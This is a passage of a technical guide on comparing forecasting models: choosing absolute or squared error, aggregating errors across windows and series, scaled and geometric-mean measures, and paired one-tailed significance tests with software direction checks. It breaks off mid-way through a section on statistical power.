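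The paper mainly addresses a dispute in meteorology. Developers can train AI weather models on squared error, whereas physics-based models do not minimise any particular loss, so comparing them by RMSE may unfairly favour the AI models. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) raises the same objection. Gneiting and colleagues propose using the same statistical procedure to convert each model's output into a probability distribution, then scoring the distributions. In their simulation, all the forecasts contain the same information and correctly receive the same score, 3.52. On real weather data, the AI model GraphCast still beat the leading physics-based model, so the training loss does not account for all of its advantage.

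That method measures how much information a forecast contains rather than how good the number is as issued, which is what matters to someone who will use it unadjusted. Gneiting and colleagues still think it is better in principle to name the loss in advance, and offer their score for cases where doing so is unfair to some competitors.

Some evidence suggests that the mismatch often does little harm. Hewamalage and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Koutsandreas and co-authors, who found that training on one measure and evaluating on another had an insignificant effect on final accuracy. This may well hold for series with roughly symmetric errors, but the spare part example shows that it can't hold in general.

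The simplest remedy is to train both models on the loss used in the test. The analyst may be unable to retrain the established model if it is a commercial product or a physical simulation. In that case, the test can still show which model's forecasts had the lower loss, but the analyst should not attribute the difference to the new model's design.

### How often the two measures disagree

*QuitoBench* (2026), a benchmark of traffic to computer applications, ranked ten models by MAE and by MSE on 1,290 series, each under 18 set-ups. (MSE and RMSE always rank models identically on the same set of errors.) The rank correlation between the two overall orders was 0.73, where 1 means identical orders. CrossFormer came first on both measures, and the same three models came last. But within individual combinations of series and set-up, the same model had both the lowest MAE and the lowest MSE only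 54 per cent of the time.

The paper attributes the changes in the middle of the ranking to squared error's greater sensitivity to large misses. Training loss may also have contributed. The researchers trained five of the ten models on squared error, and all five had a better average rank by MSE than by MAE. All three foundation models, which the researchers used without further training, had a worse average rank by MSE. Chronos-2 fell from second by MAE to fifth by MSE. This pattern does not establish that training loss contributed, because the five models were also trained on the benchmark's data and the foundation models were not.

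The two measures agreed more closely in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026), which compared 25 methods on the monthly spending of 1,887 business customers. It used versions of the MAE and RMSE scaled by the error of a simple benchmark. The rank correlation between the two orders, calculated from the published averages, is about 0.90, but the best method still differed. DeepAR, a neural network trained on all the customers together, had the lowest scaled RMSE, at 0.806 against 0.831 for the foundation model TimesFM 2.5. TimesFM 2.5 had the lowest scaled MAE, at 0.926 against 0.932 for DeepAR.

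Islam and Mohammed also found two methods that had a lower scaled RMSE than the company's existing method but did significantly worse in a test on absolute errors. They attribute this to the choice of loss. That can't fully explain the result for one of the two, LightGBM, because its scaled MAE was also lower (1.002 against 1.216). The reversal must have come at least partly from pooling unscaled errors in the test, which gives large customers more weight.

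*ModelRadar* (Cerqueira et al., 2025) reports that most measures agree on the best model when the sample is large enough, and the overall results of *QuitoBench* fit that claim. But a large sample removes only disagreement due to chance. Even after a million outcomes, the mean and median forecasts in the weather simulation would still do best on different measures, because the mean minimizes expected squared error and the median minimizes expected absolute error.

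### Reporting both or naming one

Maciejowska, Uniejewski and Weron (2022), in *Forecasting Electricity Prices*, advise reporting both absolute and squared error, especially when comparing regressions with neural networks. Analysts usually fit regressions by minimising squared errors and often train neural networks on absolute errors, so either measure alone could favour one type of model. Islam and Mohammed treat agreement between the two measures as evidence and disagreement as a warning. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) reports four measures, on the grounds that a paper with a single one "has made a choice it usually does not defend".

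That paper cites a 2020 article by Stephan Kolassa in support. Hewamalage and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same article, that an analyst who uses several measures needs a separate forecast for each. Gneiting agrees that forecasters in a competition with two losses should be free to submit two numbers. For the spare part, these would be 0 for the MAE and 4 for the RMSE. Gneiting accepts scoring one forecast with several measures only if all of them are consistent for the same target, and the MAE and RMSE are not.

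Hewamalage and colleagues allow an exception for users who need one forecast to do reasonably well by several measures. This is common. For example, a company may publish one demand forecast that both its warehouse and its accountants use. Reporting both MAE and RMSE is then a useful check.

Reporting both MAE and RMSE in a table of results is sound, but testing both is risky. An analyst who tests both losses at the 5 per cent level and reports whichever result is significant has two chances of a false rejection, so the true rate can approach 10 per cent. It is better to choose one loss for the test before seeing any errors from the test period, and to report the other average only as a description. If the two averages rank the models differently, the analyst should say so and look for the windows responsible.

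### A rule for choosing

If the person who requested the forecast specified a target, the analyst should use squared error for a mean and absolute error for a median. Otherwise, the analyst should ask what consequences a forecast error would have and how the user will use the forecast.

| Use of the forecast | Target | Loss for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra unit of error costs the same, in either direction | Median | Absolute error |
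| Doubling the error quadruples the cost | Mean | Squared error |
| The user will add forecasts up into an expected total | Mean | Squared error |
| A unit of shortage costs three times as much as a unit of surplus | 75th percentile | Absolute error, with shortages weighted three to one |

The third row applies because the means of several quantities add up to the mean of their total, while their medians generally don't add up to the median of the total. Neither the MAE nor the RMSE is suitable in the last row. With those costs, the best forecast for the spare part is 10, which scores worst of the three forecasts on both measures.

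If the costs are unknown, the analyst can examine errors from before the test period and apply Hodson's argument, using squared error if those errors look normal and absolute error if they have heavier tails. This is reasonable only if the outcomes are roughly symmetric, since otherwise the choice of loss also changes the target.

In the running example, suppose again that every unit of error costs the company £1. The analyst would then name absolute error as the loss for the test and check that model B was not the only model trained to minimise it.

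## Combining errors from windows of different length and scale

In the running example, each forecast window has one target period and one error. Most real windows are longer, like the 30-day windows in Neupane's electricity study. The analyst can then either pool the errors from all the windows into one average, or score each window and average the scores.

### Pooling the errors or scoring each window first

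Averaging the windows' MAEs gives the same result as pooling their daily errors if the windows are equally long. Two 30-day windows with MAEs of 4 and 6 have an average MAE of 5, and pooling gives (120 + 180) / 60 = 5. But if a 10-day window has an MAE of 2 and a 30-day window has an MAE of 6, the average is 4, while the pooled MAE is (20 + 180) / 40 = 5. The average is lower because it gives each day in the short window three times as much weight as each day in the long one.

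For the RMSE, the two methods can disagree even when the windows are equally long, because scoring each window first means taking the square root before averaging. For windows of equal length,

pooled RMSE² = (average of window RMSEs)² + variance of the window RMSEs

The average of the window RMSEs is therefore never higher than the pooled RMSE, and the two are equal only if every window has the same RMSE. The difference can change which model wins:

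| | RMSE, window 1 | RMSE, window 2 | Average of the two | Pooled RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 5 | 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Model Y | 2 | 7.5 | 4.75 | 5.49 |

Model Y has the lower average RMSE but the higher pooled RMSE, which is √[(2² + 7.5²) / 2] = 5.49. Both calculations are correct. Pooling suits a user whose costs rise with the square of each error, because it gives an error of a given size the same weight in every window. Averaging the window RMSEs suits a user whose cost is proportional to each window's RMSE, which is probably rare.

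Averaging RMSEs across very short windows gives a score that behaves like MAE. When a window has one target period, its RMSE equals the absolute error, so the average of the twelve window RMSEs in the running example is each model's MAE. The best forecast under this score is then the median, although a reader would expect the mean from the name RMSE.

Researchers do report averages of this kind. *Evaluating Predictor-Corrector Dependence in Hard-Constrained Climate Emulators* (2026), a study of fast imitations of climate models, averages the RMSE over seven forecast starts before calculating the percentage improvement. The average is a legitimate summary, but readers can't recover the pooled RMSE from it without knowing how much the seven values varied.

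### Why large values and distant targets dominate

Hewamalage and colleagues point out that an MAE of 10 is probably good for a series that averages 1,000 and very bad for one that averages 1. The average of the raw errors from two such series mostly reflects accuracy on the larger one.

Suppose a shop forecasts weekly sales of a popular product and a niche one. The old model's MAEs are 50 and 2 units, and the new model's are 52 and 1. The old model has the lower average, 26.0 against 26.5, even though the new one halves the error on the niche product and is only 4 per cent worse on the popular one. The popular product accounts for 96 per cent of the old model's total absolute error. If each product's errors were all the same size, the popular product would account for 99.8 per cent of the total squared error.

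The same thing happens within a single growing series. If demand doubles between the first window and the last, and errors grow in proportion, the last window contributes twice as much as the first to the MAE and four times as much to the MSE.

Sometimes this weighting is what the user wants. If a unit of error costs the shop £1 for either product, the old model's errors do cost less in total. But the weighting can also come from an arbitrary choice of units, for example when one series is in kilowatts and another in megawatts.

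Distant targets can also dominate, because errors often grow with the horizon. In a random walk, each value equals the previous one plus an unpredictable step, and the typical error of the best forecast grows with the square root of the horizon. For such a series, the last ten days of a 30-day window account for 45 per cent of the expected absolute error and 55 per cent of the expected squared error, compared with 20 and 12 per cent for the first ten days.

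How much the error grows with the forecast horizon varies a lot between real series. Wen, Gifford and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Generic Transformer*, report errors at three horizons for several foundation models. On coastal measurements taken every 20 minutes, the scaled error of TimesFM 2.5 rose from 0.40 for 9-step forecasts to 1.32 for 216-step forecasts. On hourly Australian solar data, it stayed at about 0.6 from 24 steps to 168. An analyst should therefore check the errors at each horizon before assuming that the longer horizons dominate the combined error.

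### Dividing by the error of a simple baseline

One remedy is to compare each error with that of a simple baseline forecast. The naive forecast repeats the last observed value, and the seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same point in the last season, such as the same weekday last week. The relative MAE of a window or series is:

relative MAE = model's MAE / baseline's MAE, over the same target periods

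A relative MAE of 0.8 means the model's average error was 20 per cent smaller than the baseline's. The units cancel, so relative MAEs from different series are comparable.

Calculating the ratio separately for each target period and averaging the results is risky, because the baseline will sometimes be almost exactly right, and dividing by a tiny error gives an enormous ratio. If the model's and the baseline's errors are independent and normal with mean zero, the ratio has no finite mean, so its average does not converge, however many periods are included.

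Dividing one average by another is safer but can still fail. In a series with many zeros, the naive forecast may have zero error for a whole window, which makes the relative MAE infinite or undefined. If the last value before the origin is an outlier, the naive forecast repeats it throughout the window, and every competing model looks excellent by comparison.

### The mean absolute scaled error

Hyndman and Koehler (2005), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, found many of the usual measures inadequate and proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) as the standard for comparisons across series. It takes its scale from the history before the forecast origin. With observations y₁ to y_T in that history,

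MASE = MAE over the target periods / [(|y₂ − y₁| + … + |y_T − y_(T−1)|) / (T − 1)]

The denominator is the naive forecast's average one-step-ahead error on past data. For seasonal data, the analyst replaces each one-step difference with the difference from the same point in the previous season. A squared version, the root mean squared scaled error, divides the MSE by the average squared difference and takes the square root.

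Within any window, the MASE divides both models' errors by the same denominator, so it ranks them the same way as the MAE. It changes only how much each window or series counts in the overall average. *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* (Franses, 2015) supports the MASE because it fits the standard tests of equal forecast accuracy, whereas various other measures lack the statistical properties those tests require.

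A MASE above 1 means that a model is worse than the naive forecast only for one-step forecasts, and only if the target periods were as hard to forecast as the history. For a random walk, the naive forecast would have a MASE of about 3.7 over a 30-day window, because the numerator averages errors at horizons of up to 30 days, while the denominator averages only one-day errors.

The MASE fails when the history is almost flat. Suppose 99 series each have a MASE of 0.8, and the hundredth has historically changed by only 0.01 a day. If the forecast for that series misses by 1, its scaled error is 100, which raises the average over all the series from 0.80 to 1.79. *This Time is Different* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of computer-monitoring data, deals with this by reporting near-constant series separately, without scaling.

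A sudden shift in level also makes the historical scale unsuitable for the target periods. If daily changes were about 2 units before the shift and 20 after it, scaled errors in the later windows will be roughly ten times too large. Recalculating the denominator at each origin, as in *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026), helps, but the denominator adjusts slowly when it is calculated from an expanding history.

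### Geometric means of ratios

An ordinary average of error ratios can also make each of two models look worse when the other is the baseline. Suppose model P's error is twice model Q's on one series and half of Q's on another. P's average ratio to Q is (2 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.25, so P seems 25 per cent worse, but Q's average ratio to P is also 1.25.

The geometric mean solves this. For ratios r₁ to r_n, it is:

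(r₁ × r₂ × … × r_n)^(1/n) = exp[(log r₁ + … + log r_n) / n]

Here the geometric mean is √(2 × 0.5) = 1 whichever model is the baseline. In general, changing the baseline multiplies every model's score by the same number, so the ranking stays the same. *DPAL* (2026), a paper on financial forecasting, uses geometric means of MSE ratios so that data sets with numerically larger errors do not dominate.

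For the shop, the ratios of the new model's error to the old model's are 1.04 and 0.50, with a geometric mean of 0.72. By this measure the new model is 28 per cent better, although its total error is higher, at 53 units against 52. The geometric mean measures typical proportional improvement and does not account for the cost of the errors.

The geometric mean also gives tiny errors a lot of influence. Cutting an error from 0.02 to 0.01 counts as much as cutting one from 200 to 100, and a single zero makes the product zero. To avoid this, *This Time is Different* uses a shifted geometric mean, which adds a constant to every score before averaging the logarithms and subtracts it afterwards.

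### What a published rule implies

Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, set out their aggregation rule in full. The benchmark has 100 forecasting tasks, each consisting of a data set, a horizon and a set of windows. The rule has four steps:

1. Calculate the MASE of each model in each window and average it over the task's windows.
2. Divide by the seasonal naive forecast's score on the same task.
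3. Replace ratios below 0.01 with 0.01 and ratios above 100 with 100.
4. Take the geometric mean over the 100 tasks and subtract it from 1 to get a "skill score".

Under this rule, every task has the same weight, whether it has five series and 20 windows or 5,000 series and a single window. The limits in step 3 are loose enough that one task with a ratio of 0.01 instead of 1 would cut the geometric mean by 4.5 per cent. That is far more than the gap between the foundation models TimesFM 2.5 and TiRex, whose skill scores are 30.2 and 30.0 per cent.

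Shchur and colleagues also report win rates, which measure how often a model beats its rivals but not by how much. FlowState has a higher win rate than TabPFN-TS (70.5 against 63.9 per cent) but a lower skill score (27.8 against 29.8 per cent), so which model is more accurate depends on the rule used to combine the results.

*WhatIf-Bench* (2026) uses the same kind of skill score, but its baseline is the plain naive forecast. A score of 30 per cent there would not mean the same as in *fev-bench*, whose seasonal naive baseline is often harder to beat.

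*It's TIME* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) also gives each task equal weight, but defines a task as one data set at one horizon. Wen and colleagues count three horizons for 24 of the 50 data sets and one for each of the other 26. Those 24 therefore supply 72 of the 98 tasks, or 73 per cent of the weight.

When Qiao and colleagues averaged over individual variables instead of tasks, the rankings changed. They call the right level of aggregation an open question. Their rankings by variable cover groups with particular features, such as a strong trend, so the choice of group may explain some of the change. The level of aggregation probably still matters, because a data set with 500 variables counts once when averaging over tasks and 500 times when averaging over variables.

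### What counts as one observation

The aggregation rule also determines whether a later test treats a period, a window, a series or a whole task as one observation. The test result depends on the average loss difference, how much the differences vary and how many there are, so counting too many observations makes the result look more certain than it is.

Twelve windows of 30 days give 360 daily loss differences, but these are rarely 360 independent observations. All 30 forecasts in a window start from the same origin, and a model that misjudges the level there may be wrong for weeks. Suppose any two days in the same window have loss differences with a correlation of ρ, and the windows are independent of each other. The variance of the overall average is then 1 + 29ρ times what it would be for independent days:

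| Correlation within a window | Variance multiplied by | Equivalent number of independent days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 360 |
| 0.2 | 6.8 | 53 |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 23 |
| 1 | 30 | 12 |

Even a correlation of 0.2 removes most of the apparent evidence. The simplest remedy is to average the loss differences within each window and test the twelve averages. Correlation within a window then no longer invalidates the test, though correlation between windows still needs a correction. The disadvantage is that the variation must be estimated from only twelve values.

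Under squared error, the analyst should run the test on each window's MSE, not its RMSE. For models X and Y above, the differences in MSE are 25 − 4 = 21 and 25 − 56.25 = −31.25. Their average of −5.1 favours X, as does the pooled RMSE. The differences in RMSE are 3 and −2.5, and their average of +0.25 favours Y.

In electricity markets, a day is often a natural window. In *LASSO Principal Component Averaging*, Uniejewski and Maciejowska (2022) forecast all 24 hourly prices for the next day at once and evaluated 916 days, which gives 21,984 hourly errors per market. These errors may not be independent, because an unexpected change in the wind can affect many hours of the same day. Averaging the loss over each day still leaves plenty of observations (916). Each hour can also be tested separately, but that has its own problems.

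The number of series can inflate the count too. Islam and Mohammed tested 126 pooled errors for total spending in their marketplace and found no method significantly better than the baseline. When they tested tens of thousands of errors for individual buyers, almost every difference was significant at p < 0.0001. The buyers share the same calendar months, so one shock to demand affects thousands of errors. As a check, Islam and Mohammed averaged the loss differences across buyers within each month and repeated the test on the 25 monthly averages.

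They attribute the contrast to how many errors the evaluator pools, but that explains only part of it. Forecasting a total is a different problem from forecasting each buyer, because errors for individual buyers can cancel out in the total. In their data, the baseline's rank got steadily worse as they split the total into more groups.

Other researchers estimate uncertainty with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the results with replacement to see how much the overall score varies, and they keep related errors together when they resample. *OpenMHC* (2026), a benchmark of data from wearable devices, resamples whole participants, because one person's days may be correlated even when the forecast targets do not overlap. Wen and colleagues keep all the horizons of a data set together, which reduces the 97 cases of the GIFT-Eval benchmark to 55 clusters. Their model's overall MASE was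 1.3 per cent higher than Chronos-2's, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.3 per cent lower to 4.1 per cent higher, so the two models were statistically indistinguishable.

The choice of observation also determines what the result applies to. Resampling the tasks in *fev-bench* shows whether a model would keep its lead on a different selection of tasks, but not whether it would keep its lead on the same tasks next year. To show that, the analyst needs many windows spread over time, not thousands more series from the same month.

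## Running the one-tailed paired test

The analyst has chosen a loss in advance and now has one loss difference per forecast window. A paired t-test divides the average loss difference by a measure of how much that average would vary by chance. In the one-tailed version, the analyst rejects equal accuracy in favour of the new model only if the average is far enough above zero.

### The procedure

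1. Before looking at any errors from the test period, fix the loss, the direction and the significance level. In the running example, these are absolute error, an improvement by model B, and 5 per cent.
2. Calculate the loss difference d in each window, as A's loss minus B's.
3. Calculate the mean of the n differences, d̄.
4. Calculate their standard deviation, s = √[sum of (d − d̄)² / (n − 1)].
5. Divide s by √n. The result is the standard error, which estimates how much the mean would typically vary from one set of n windows to another.
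6. Calculate t = d̄ / (s/√n).
7. Find the probability of a value at least as high as t in the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. This is the one-tailed p-value, and the analyst rejects the null if it is below the chosen level.

The null hypothesis is that the expected loss difference is zero, and the alternative is that it is positive. The differences in the running example are these:

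| Window | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error, A − B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −3 |
| Squared error, A − B | 12 | 8 | 40 | 21 | 11 | 13 | 20 | 7 | −11 | −17 | 5 | −57 |

The differences in absolute error sum to 12, so their mean is 1.00, which equals the difference between the two MAEs. Their squared deviations from the mean sum to 40, which gives s = √(40/11) = 1.91 and a standard error of 1.91/√12 = 0.55. So t = 1.00/0.55 = 1.82, and with 11 degrees of freedom the one-tailed p-value is about 0.048.

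The t distribution is wider than the normal distribution because the analyst has to estimate the standard deviation from the same few differences. The normal distribution would give a p-value of 0.035, which overstates the evidence.

Even with the right distribution, the result is only just significant. The critical value of t is 1.80, so the mean difference had to be at least 0.99, and it was 1.00. If model B had missed by 12 in the last window instead of 11, the p-value would have been about 0.08.

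Luger (2004), in *Exact Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy*, points out that the p-value is exact only if the loss differences are independent across windows and normally distributed. Twelve whole numbers between −3 and 4 are not normally distributed, but the t-test can tolerate some departure from normality. Luger simulated pairs of equally accurate forecasts and compared their squared errors, whose differences are not normal. For independent forecasts one step ahead, a test algebraically identical to the paired t-test rejected equal accuracy close to the stated 5 per cent of the time, and somewhat less often with only eight forecasts. The errors themselves were normal, though, so the simulations don't show how the test performs when a model occasionally makes a huge error.

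### The gain from pairing

Ignoring the pairing would mean treating each model's twelve absolute errors as a separate sample. The variance is 3.18 for A's absolute errors and 9.36 for B's, so the standard error of the difference in means would be √[(3.18 + 9.36)/12] = 1.02. The mean difference is still 1.00, but t falls to 0.98 and the p-value rises to about 0.17.

Pairing reduces the standard error because both models tend to do badly in the same windows. The variance of the loss differences is:

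variance of A's losses + variance of B's losses − 2 × their covariance

The correlation between the two models' absolute errors is about 0.82, and their covariance is 4.45. The variance of the differences is therefore 3.18 + 9.36 − 8.91 = 3.64, less than a third of what it would be if the errors were uncorrelated. With unpaired samples, the analyst would need about 41 windows per model instead of 12 to get the same standard error.

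Pairing raises the critical value slightly, from 1.72 to 1.80, because there are 11 degrees of freedom instead of 22. It would have no offsetting benefit if the two models' losses were uncorrelated, but forecasts of the same quantity usually have correlated errors. DelSole and Tippett (2016), in *Forecast Comparison Based on Random Walks*, observe that different climate forecasts tend to "bust for the same event".

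In an earlier paper, *Comparing Forecast Skill* (2014), the same two researchers showed that tests which ignore this correlation are biased towards finding no difference, and that the bias is substantial for typical seasonal forecasts. DelSole (2018), in *Recent Developments in Forecast Quality Assessment*, warns that forecasters may have missed some real improvements in their models as a result. In the running example, the unpaired test gives no reason to prefer model B, so it would miss a real improvement if B is better.

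### Squared errors and the "RMSE test"

With squared errors, the mean difference is 52/12 = 4.33, the standard deviation is 24.2 and the standard error is 6.99. So t = 0.62 and the p-value is about 0.27. Model B still has the lower average loss, but a difference this large could easily occur by chance.

Most of the change comes from window 12, where model B missed by 11 and model A by 8. The difference of −57 lowers the mean and raises the standard error, since this one window accounts for 58 per cent of the squared deviations. Without it, the mean would be 9.91 and the p-value about 0.03. This calculation shows what drives the result, but it does not justify dropping the window, because squared error is meant to penalise large misses.

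This test uses the differences in squared error, whose mean is the difference in MSE. People often call it an RMSE test, but each model has only one RMSE for the whole record, so there are no RMSE differences to average. The documentation for a similar test in the Python library statsmodels correctly describes the squared-error option as a test of which forecast has the lower mean squared error.

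The null hypothesis is the same for MSE and RMSE, because two models with equal expected squared error also have equal long-run RMSEs. But the estimated difference in MSE and its standard error are in squared units. In the running example, the RMSEs differ by 5.76 − 5.37 = 0.39 units, and the standard error of 6.99 does not apply to that difference. The analyst can report the two RMSEs and add that a one-tailed test of the difference in MSE gave p = 0.27.

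Running the t-test on the twelve window RMSEs would not solve the problem. With one target period per window, each RMSE equals that window's absolute error, so the result would again be p = 0.048.

### Tests based on signs and ranks

Twelve loss differences are too few to check for normality. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (Diebold and Mariano, 1995), which introduced the Diebold–Mariano test, also proposed two exact tests for small samples. Their p-values are correct for any number of windows without assuming a normal distribution, although each test has other assumptions.

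The sign test applies the coin-toss calculation from the inflation example to the number of windows in which the new model had the lower loss. Model B won 9 of 12 windows, and the probability of 9 or more heads in 12 fair tosses is 299/4,096 = 0.073. It would have needed 10 wins for significance at the 5 per cent level. The result is the same for absolute and squared error, because the forecast closer to the outcome has the lower loss under both.

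The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also takes some account of size. The analyst ranks the differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. Equal values share the average of the ranks they occupy. In the running example:

| Size of difference | Windows | Rank of each | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
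| 3 | 2 | 10.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 0 |

The positive ranks add up to 4 × 3.5 + 3 × 8 + 10.5 + 12 = 60.5, out of a total of 78. If every difference were equally likely to be positive or negative, the expected sum would be 39. Of the 4,096 possible combinations of signs, 183 give a sum of 60.5 or more, so the exact p-value is 0.045. Published tables for the test assume no ties, and some software uses a normal approximation when there are ties. According to StatsDirect's *Wilcoxon's Signed Ranks Test*, the statistical language R gives exact p-values for tied data only from version 4.6.0.

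Luger's test keeps the actual sizes of the differences and randomises only their signs. If the two models are interchangeable, swapping their labels in any window only reverses the sign of the loss difference, so a difference of +4 was as likely as one of −4. The analyst computes the sum of the differences for every combination of signs and counts how many sums are at least as high as the observed one. In the running example, 267 of the 4,096 combinations give a sum of 12 or more, so p = 0.065.

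Forty windows would give more than a trillion combinations, so Luger draws a random sample of them. The p-value is then the proportion of sums at least as high as the observed one, counting the observed sum as one of the draws. In Luger's simulations, a two-sided version of this test rejected true nulls at the stated rate for every sample size from 8 to 64. For one-step forecasts, it had virtually the same power as the Diebold–Mariano test with corrected critical values, even though Luger's test does not assume normality.

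Luger's method also breaks ties between sums at random. This matters in the running example because 126 of the 267 combinations give a sum of exactly 12, so the p-value would fall between 0.034 and 0.065, and two analysts with the same data could reach opposite conclusions. Counting every tie against the new model, which gives 0.065, is more conservative and always produces the same result.

The test also needs a rule for windows in which both models have the same loss. DelSole and Tippett drop these windows from the sign test, StatsDirect drops them before ranking, and Luger gives them a random sign. The running example has no such windows, but they are common when forecasts and outcomes are small whole numbers.

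### Mean, median and symmetry

The four tests give these one-tailed p-values for the running example:

| Test | Null hypothesis about the loss differences | Absolute error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | Their mean is zero | 0.048 | 0.27 |
| Sign-flipping | They are symmetric about zero | 0.065 | 0.28 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | They are symmetric about zero | 0.045 | 0.14 |
| Sign test | Their median is zero | 0.073 | 0.073 |

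Only the first null hypothesis is directly about average loss. The sign test's null is that the median difference is zero, which means the two models are equally likely to win if there are no ties. Diebold and Lopez (1995), in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*, stress that this differs from the models having equal median losses. In the running example, the median absolute error is 5.5 for A and 3.5 for B, a gap of 2.0, but the median of the twelve differences is 1.0.

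If the differences are symmetric, their mean and median are equal, and all four tests address the same question. Luger argues that we should expect symmetry because interchangeable models must have symmetric loss differences, even if their errors are strongly correlated. But models can have the same expected loss without being interchangeable. Model B's absolute errors are much more spread out than model A's, so the two models may well not be interchangeable, even if their long-run MAEs are equal. A rejection by the sign-flipping or Wilcoxon test could partly reflect this lack of interchangeability.

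Suppose a new model comes about 1 unit closer than the old one in 90 per cent of windows, but misses by 9 units more in the other 10 per cent. Their long-run MAEs are equal, since 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. With twelve independent windows and a 5 per cent level, the tests would favour the new model this often:

| Test | Rejections in favour of the new model |
|---|---|
| Paired t-test | 28% |
| Sign-flipping | 28% |
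| Wilcoxon signed-rank | 66% |
| Sign test | 89% |

The sign test correctly shows that the new model is usually closer, as it is nine times out of ten, but this doesn't mean that its average error is lower. The t-test and sign-flipping fail because there is a 28 per cent chance that twelve windows contain none of the large misses, and no test can account for losses that are missing from the data. The t-test is therefore safest when the analyst has some other reason to think that the new model doesn't have rare, large misses.

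The test should depend on what the user needs to know. A company that loses £1 for every unit of error should care about the mean, so the paired t-test on absolute errors is appropriate, and a sign-flipping test can check the normality assumption. The sign test suits a user who only needs the closer forecast, such as an entrant in a contest where the nearest guess wins.

For absolute error, the t-test gives a p-value below 0.05 and the sign-flipping check gives one above it, so the evidence for model B is borderline. Because the result depends on the test, the analyst has to specify the test in advance, as with the loss.

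### Checking the direction in software

Setting the wrong direction turns a p-value of 0.048 into 0.952. The mistake is easy to make because "less" and "greater" can refer to either losses or accuracy, and a model with greater losses is less accurate.

The paired t-test in SciPy, a Python library, subtracts the second set of numbers from the first, and its "greater" option tests whether the first has the higher mean. To test whether model B has lower average loss than model A, an analyst should therefore enter A's losses first, then B's, and choose "greater". The same order and option work for SciPy's Wilcoxon test.

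R has two packages with Diebold–Mariano functions that use "less" in opposite senses. In Athanasopoulos and Kuroptev's *Diebold-Mariano test for predictive accuracy*, the manual page for dm.test, "less" means that the second method is less accurate than the first. In the manual for the multDM package, Drachal (2025), *Multivariate Version of the Diebold-Mariano Test*, "less" means that the first forecast is less accurate. With the established model first, the correct settings are these:

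| Function | What to enter, in order | Option for "B is better" |
|---|---|---|
| ttest_rel (SciPy) | A's losses, B's losses | "greater" |
| dm.test (R, forecast package) | A's errors, B's errors | "greater" |
| DM.test (R, multDM package) | A's forecasts, B's forecasts, outcomes | "less" |
| diebold_mariano_test (statsmodels) | Outcomes, A's forecasts, B's forecasts | None |

The statsmodels function has no setting for direction, so the analyst has to check the sign of the statistic. A positive statistic means that A had the higher average loss. The one-tailed p-value for the hypothesis that B has the lower average loss is then half the two-sided p-value. If the statistic is negative, the one-tailed p-value is 1 minus half the two-sided p-value. By default, the function also allows for correlation between windows and uses the normal distribution, so it will not reproduce the paired t-test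 unless the analyst changes those settings.

The functions also take different inputs. The SciPy function does not calculate losses, so entering signed errors would test whether the models have different biases. The other three calculate the losses themselves and use squared error by default. For one-step forecasts, dm.test gives the same result as the paired t-test, but an analyst who forgets to set its "power" option to 1 will get a p-value of 0.27 for the running example instead of 0.048.

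Even a printout with p-values for both directions can be misread. *DMARIANO*, a forum thread about the econometrics program RATS, includes output for two forecasts with MSEs of 0.040 and 0.030. The p-value is 0.00000 on the first forecast's line and 1.00000 on the second's. The tiny p-value is evidence that the first forecast's MSE is higher, though a reader might take it to mean that the first forecast is better.

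A quick way to check any function is to run it on made-up errors with an obvious winner. If the established model's errors are 5, 6, 7 and 5 and the new model's are 1, 2, 1 and 1, a one-tailed paired t-test on absolute errors should give a p-value of about 0.001. A p-value close to 1 means the direction is wrong.

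## Deciding whether one tail is justified

The p-value of 0.048 in the running example is one-tailed. A two-tailed test, which allows for a difference in either direction, gives 0.097 for the same twelve loss differences and is not significant at the 5 per cent level.

### Two pairs of hypotheses

Write μ for the expected loss difference, A's loss minus B's. The two tests have these hypotheses:

| Test | Null hypothesis | Alternative |
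|---|---|---|
| Two-tailed | μ = 0 | μ ≠ 0 |
| One-tailed | μ ≤ 0 | μ > 0 |

The one-tailed null covers every case in which B is no better than A, including those in which B is much worse. The analyst still calculates the p-value as if μ were zero, because a false rejection is most likely there. *Refiltering hypothesis tests to control sign error* (2016) gives an example in which the true difference is about 0.3 standard errors in the wrong direction, and a one-tailed test at the 5 per cent level rejects the null only 2.6 per cent of the time.

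The two-tailed p-value is the probability, if μ is zero, of a t at least as far from zero in either direction as the observed t. Because the t distribution is symmetric, this is twice the one-tailed p-value in the direction of the observed difference. In the running example, the p-value rises from 0.0483 to 0.097. The critical value rises from 1.80 to 2.20, so the mean advantage of model B required for significance rises from 0.99 to 1.21 units.

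Doubling a one-tailed p-value can be misleading if the statistic's distribution is not symmetric under the null. Gillibert, Bénichou and Falissard (2021), in *The case for balanced hypothesis tests and equal-tailed confidence intervals*, point out that a two-tailed test may then have its entire 5 per cent rejection probability in one tail without the user knowing which. In such cases, the analyst should calculate each tail probability separately.

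Software often runs a two-tailed test by default. The dm.test function by Athanasopoulos and Kuroptev does so unless the analyst sets a direction, and would give a two-tailed p-value of 0.097 for the absolute errors here.

### What one tail gains

Let δ be the true difference divided by its standard error, and let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With enough windows for the normal approximation, power at the 5 per cent level is:

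one-tailed power = Φ(δ − 1.645)

two-tailed power ≈ Φ(δ − 1.960)

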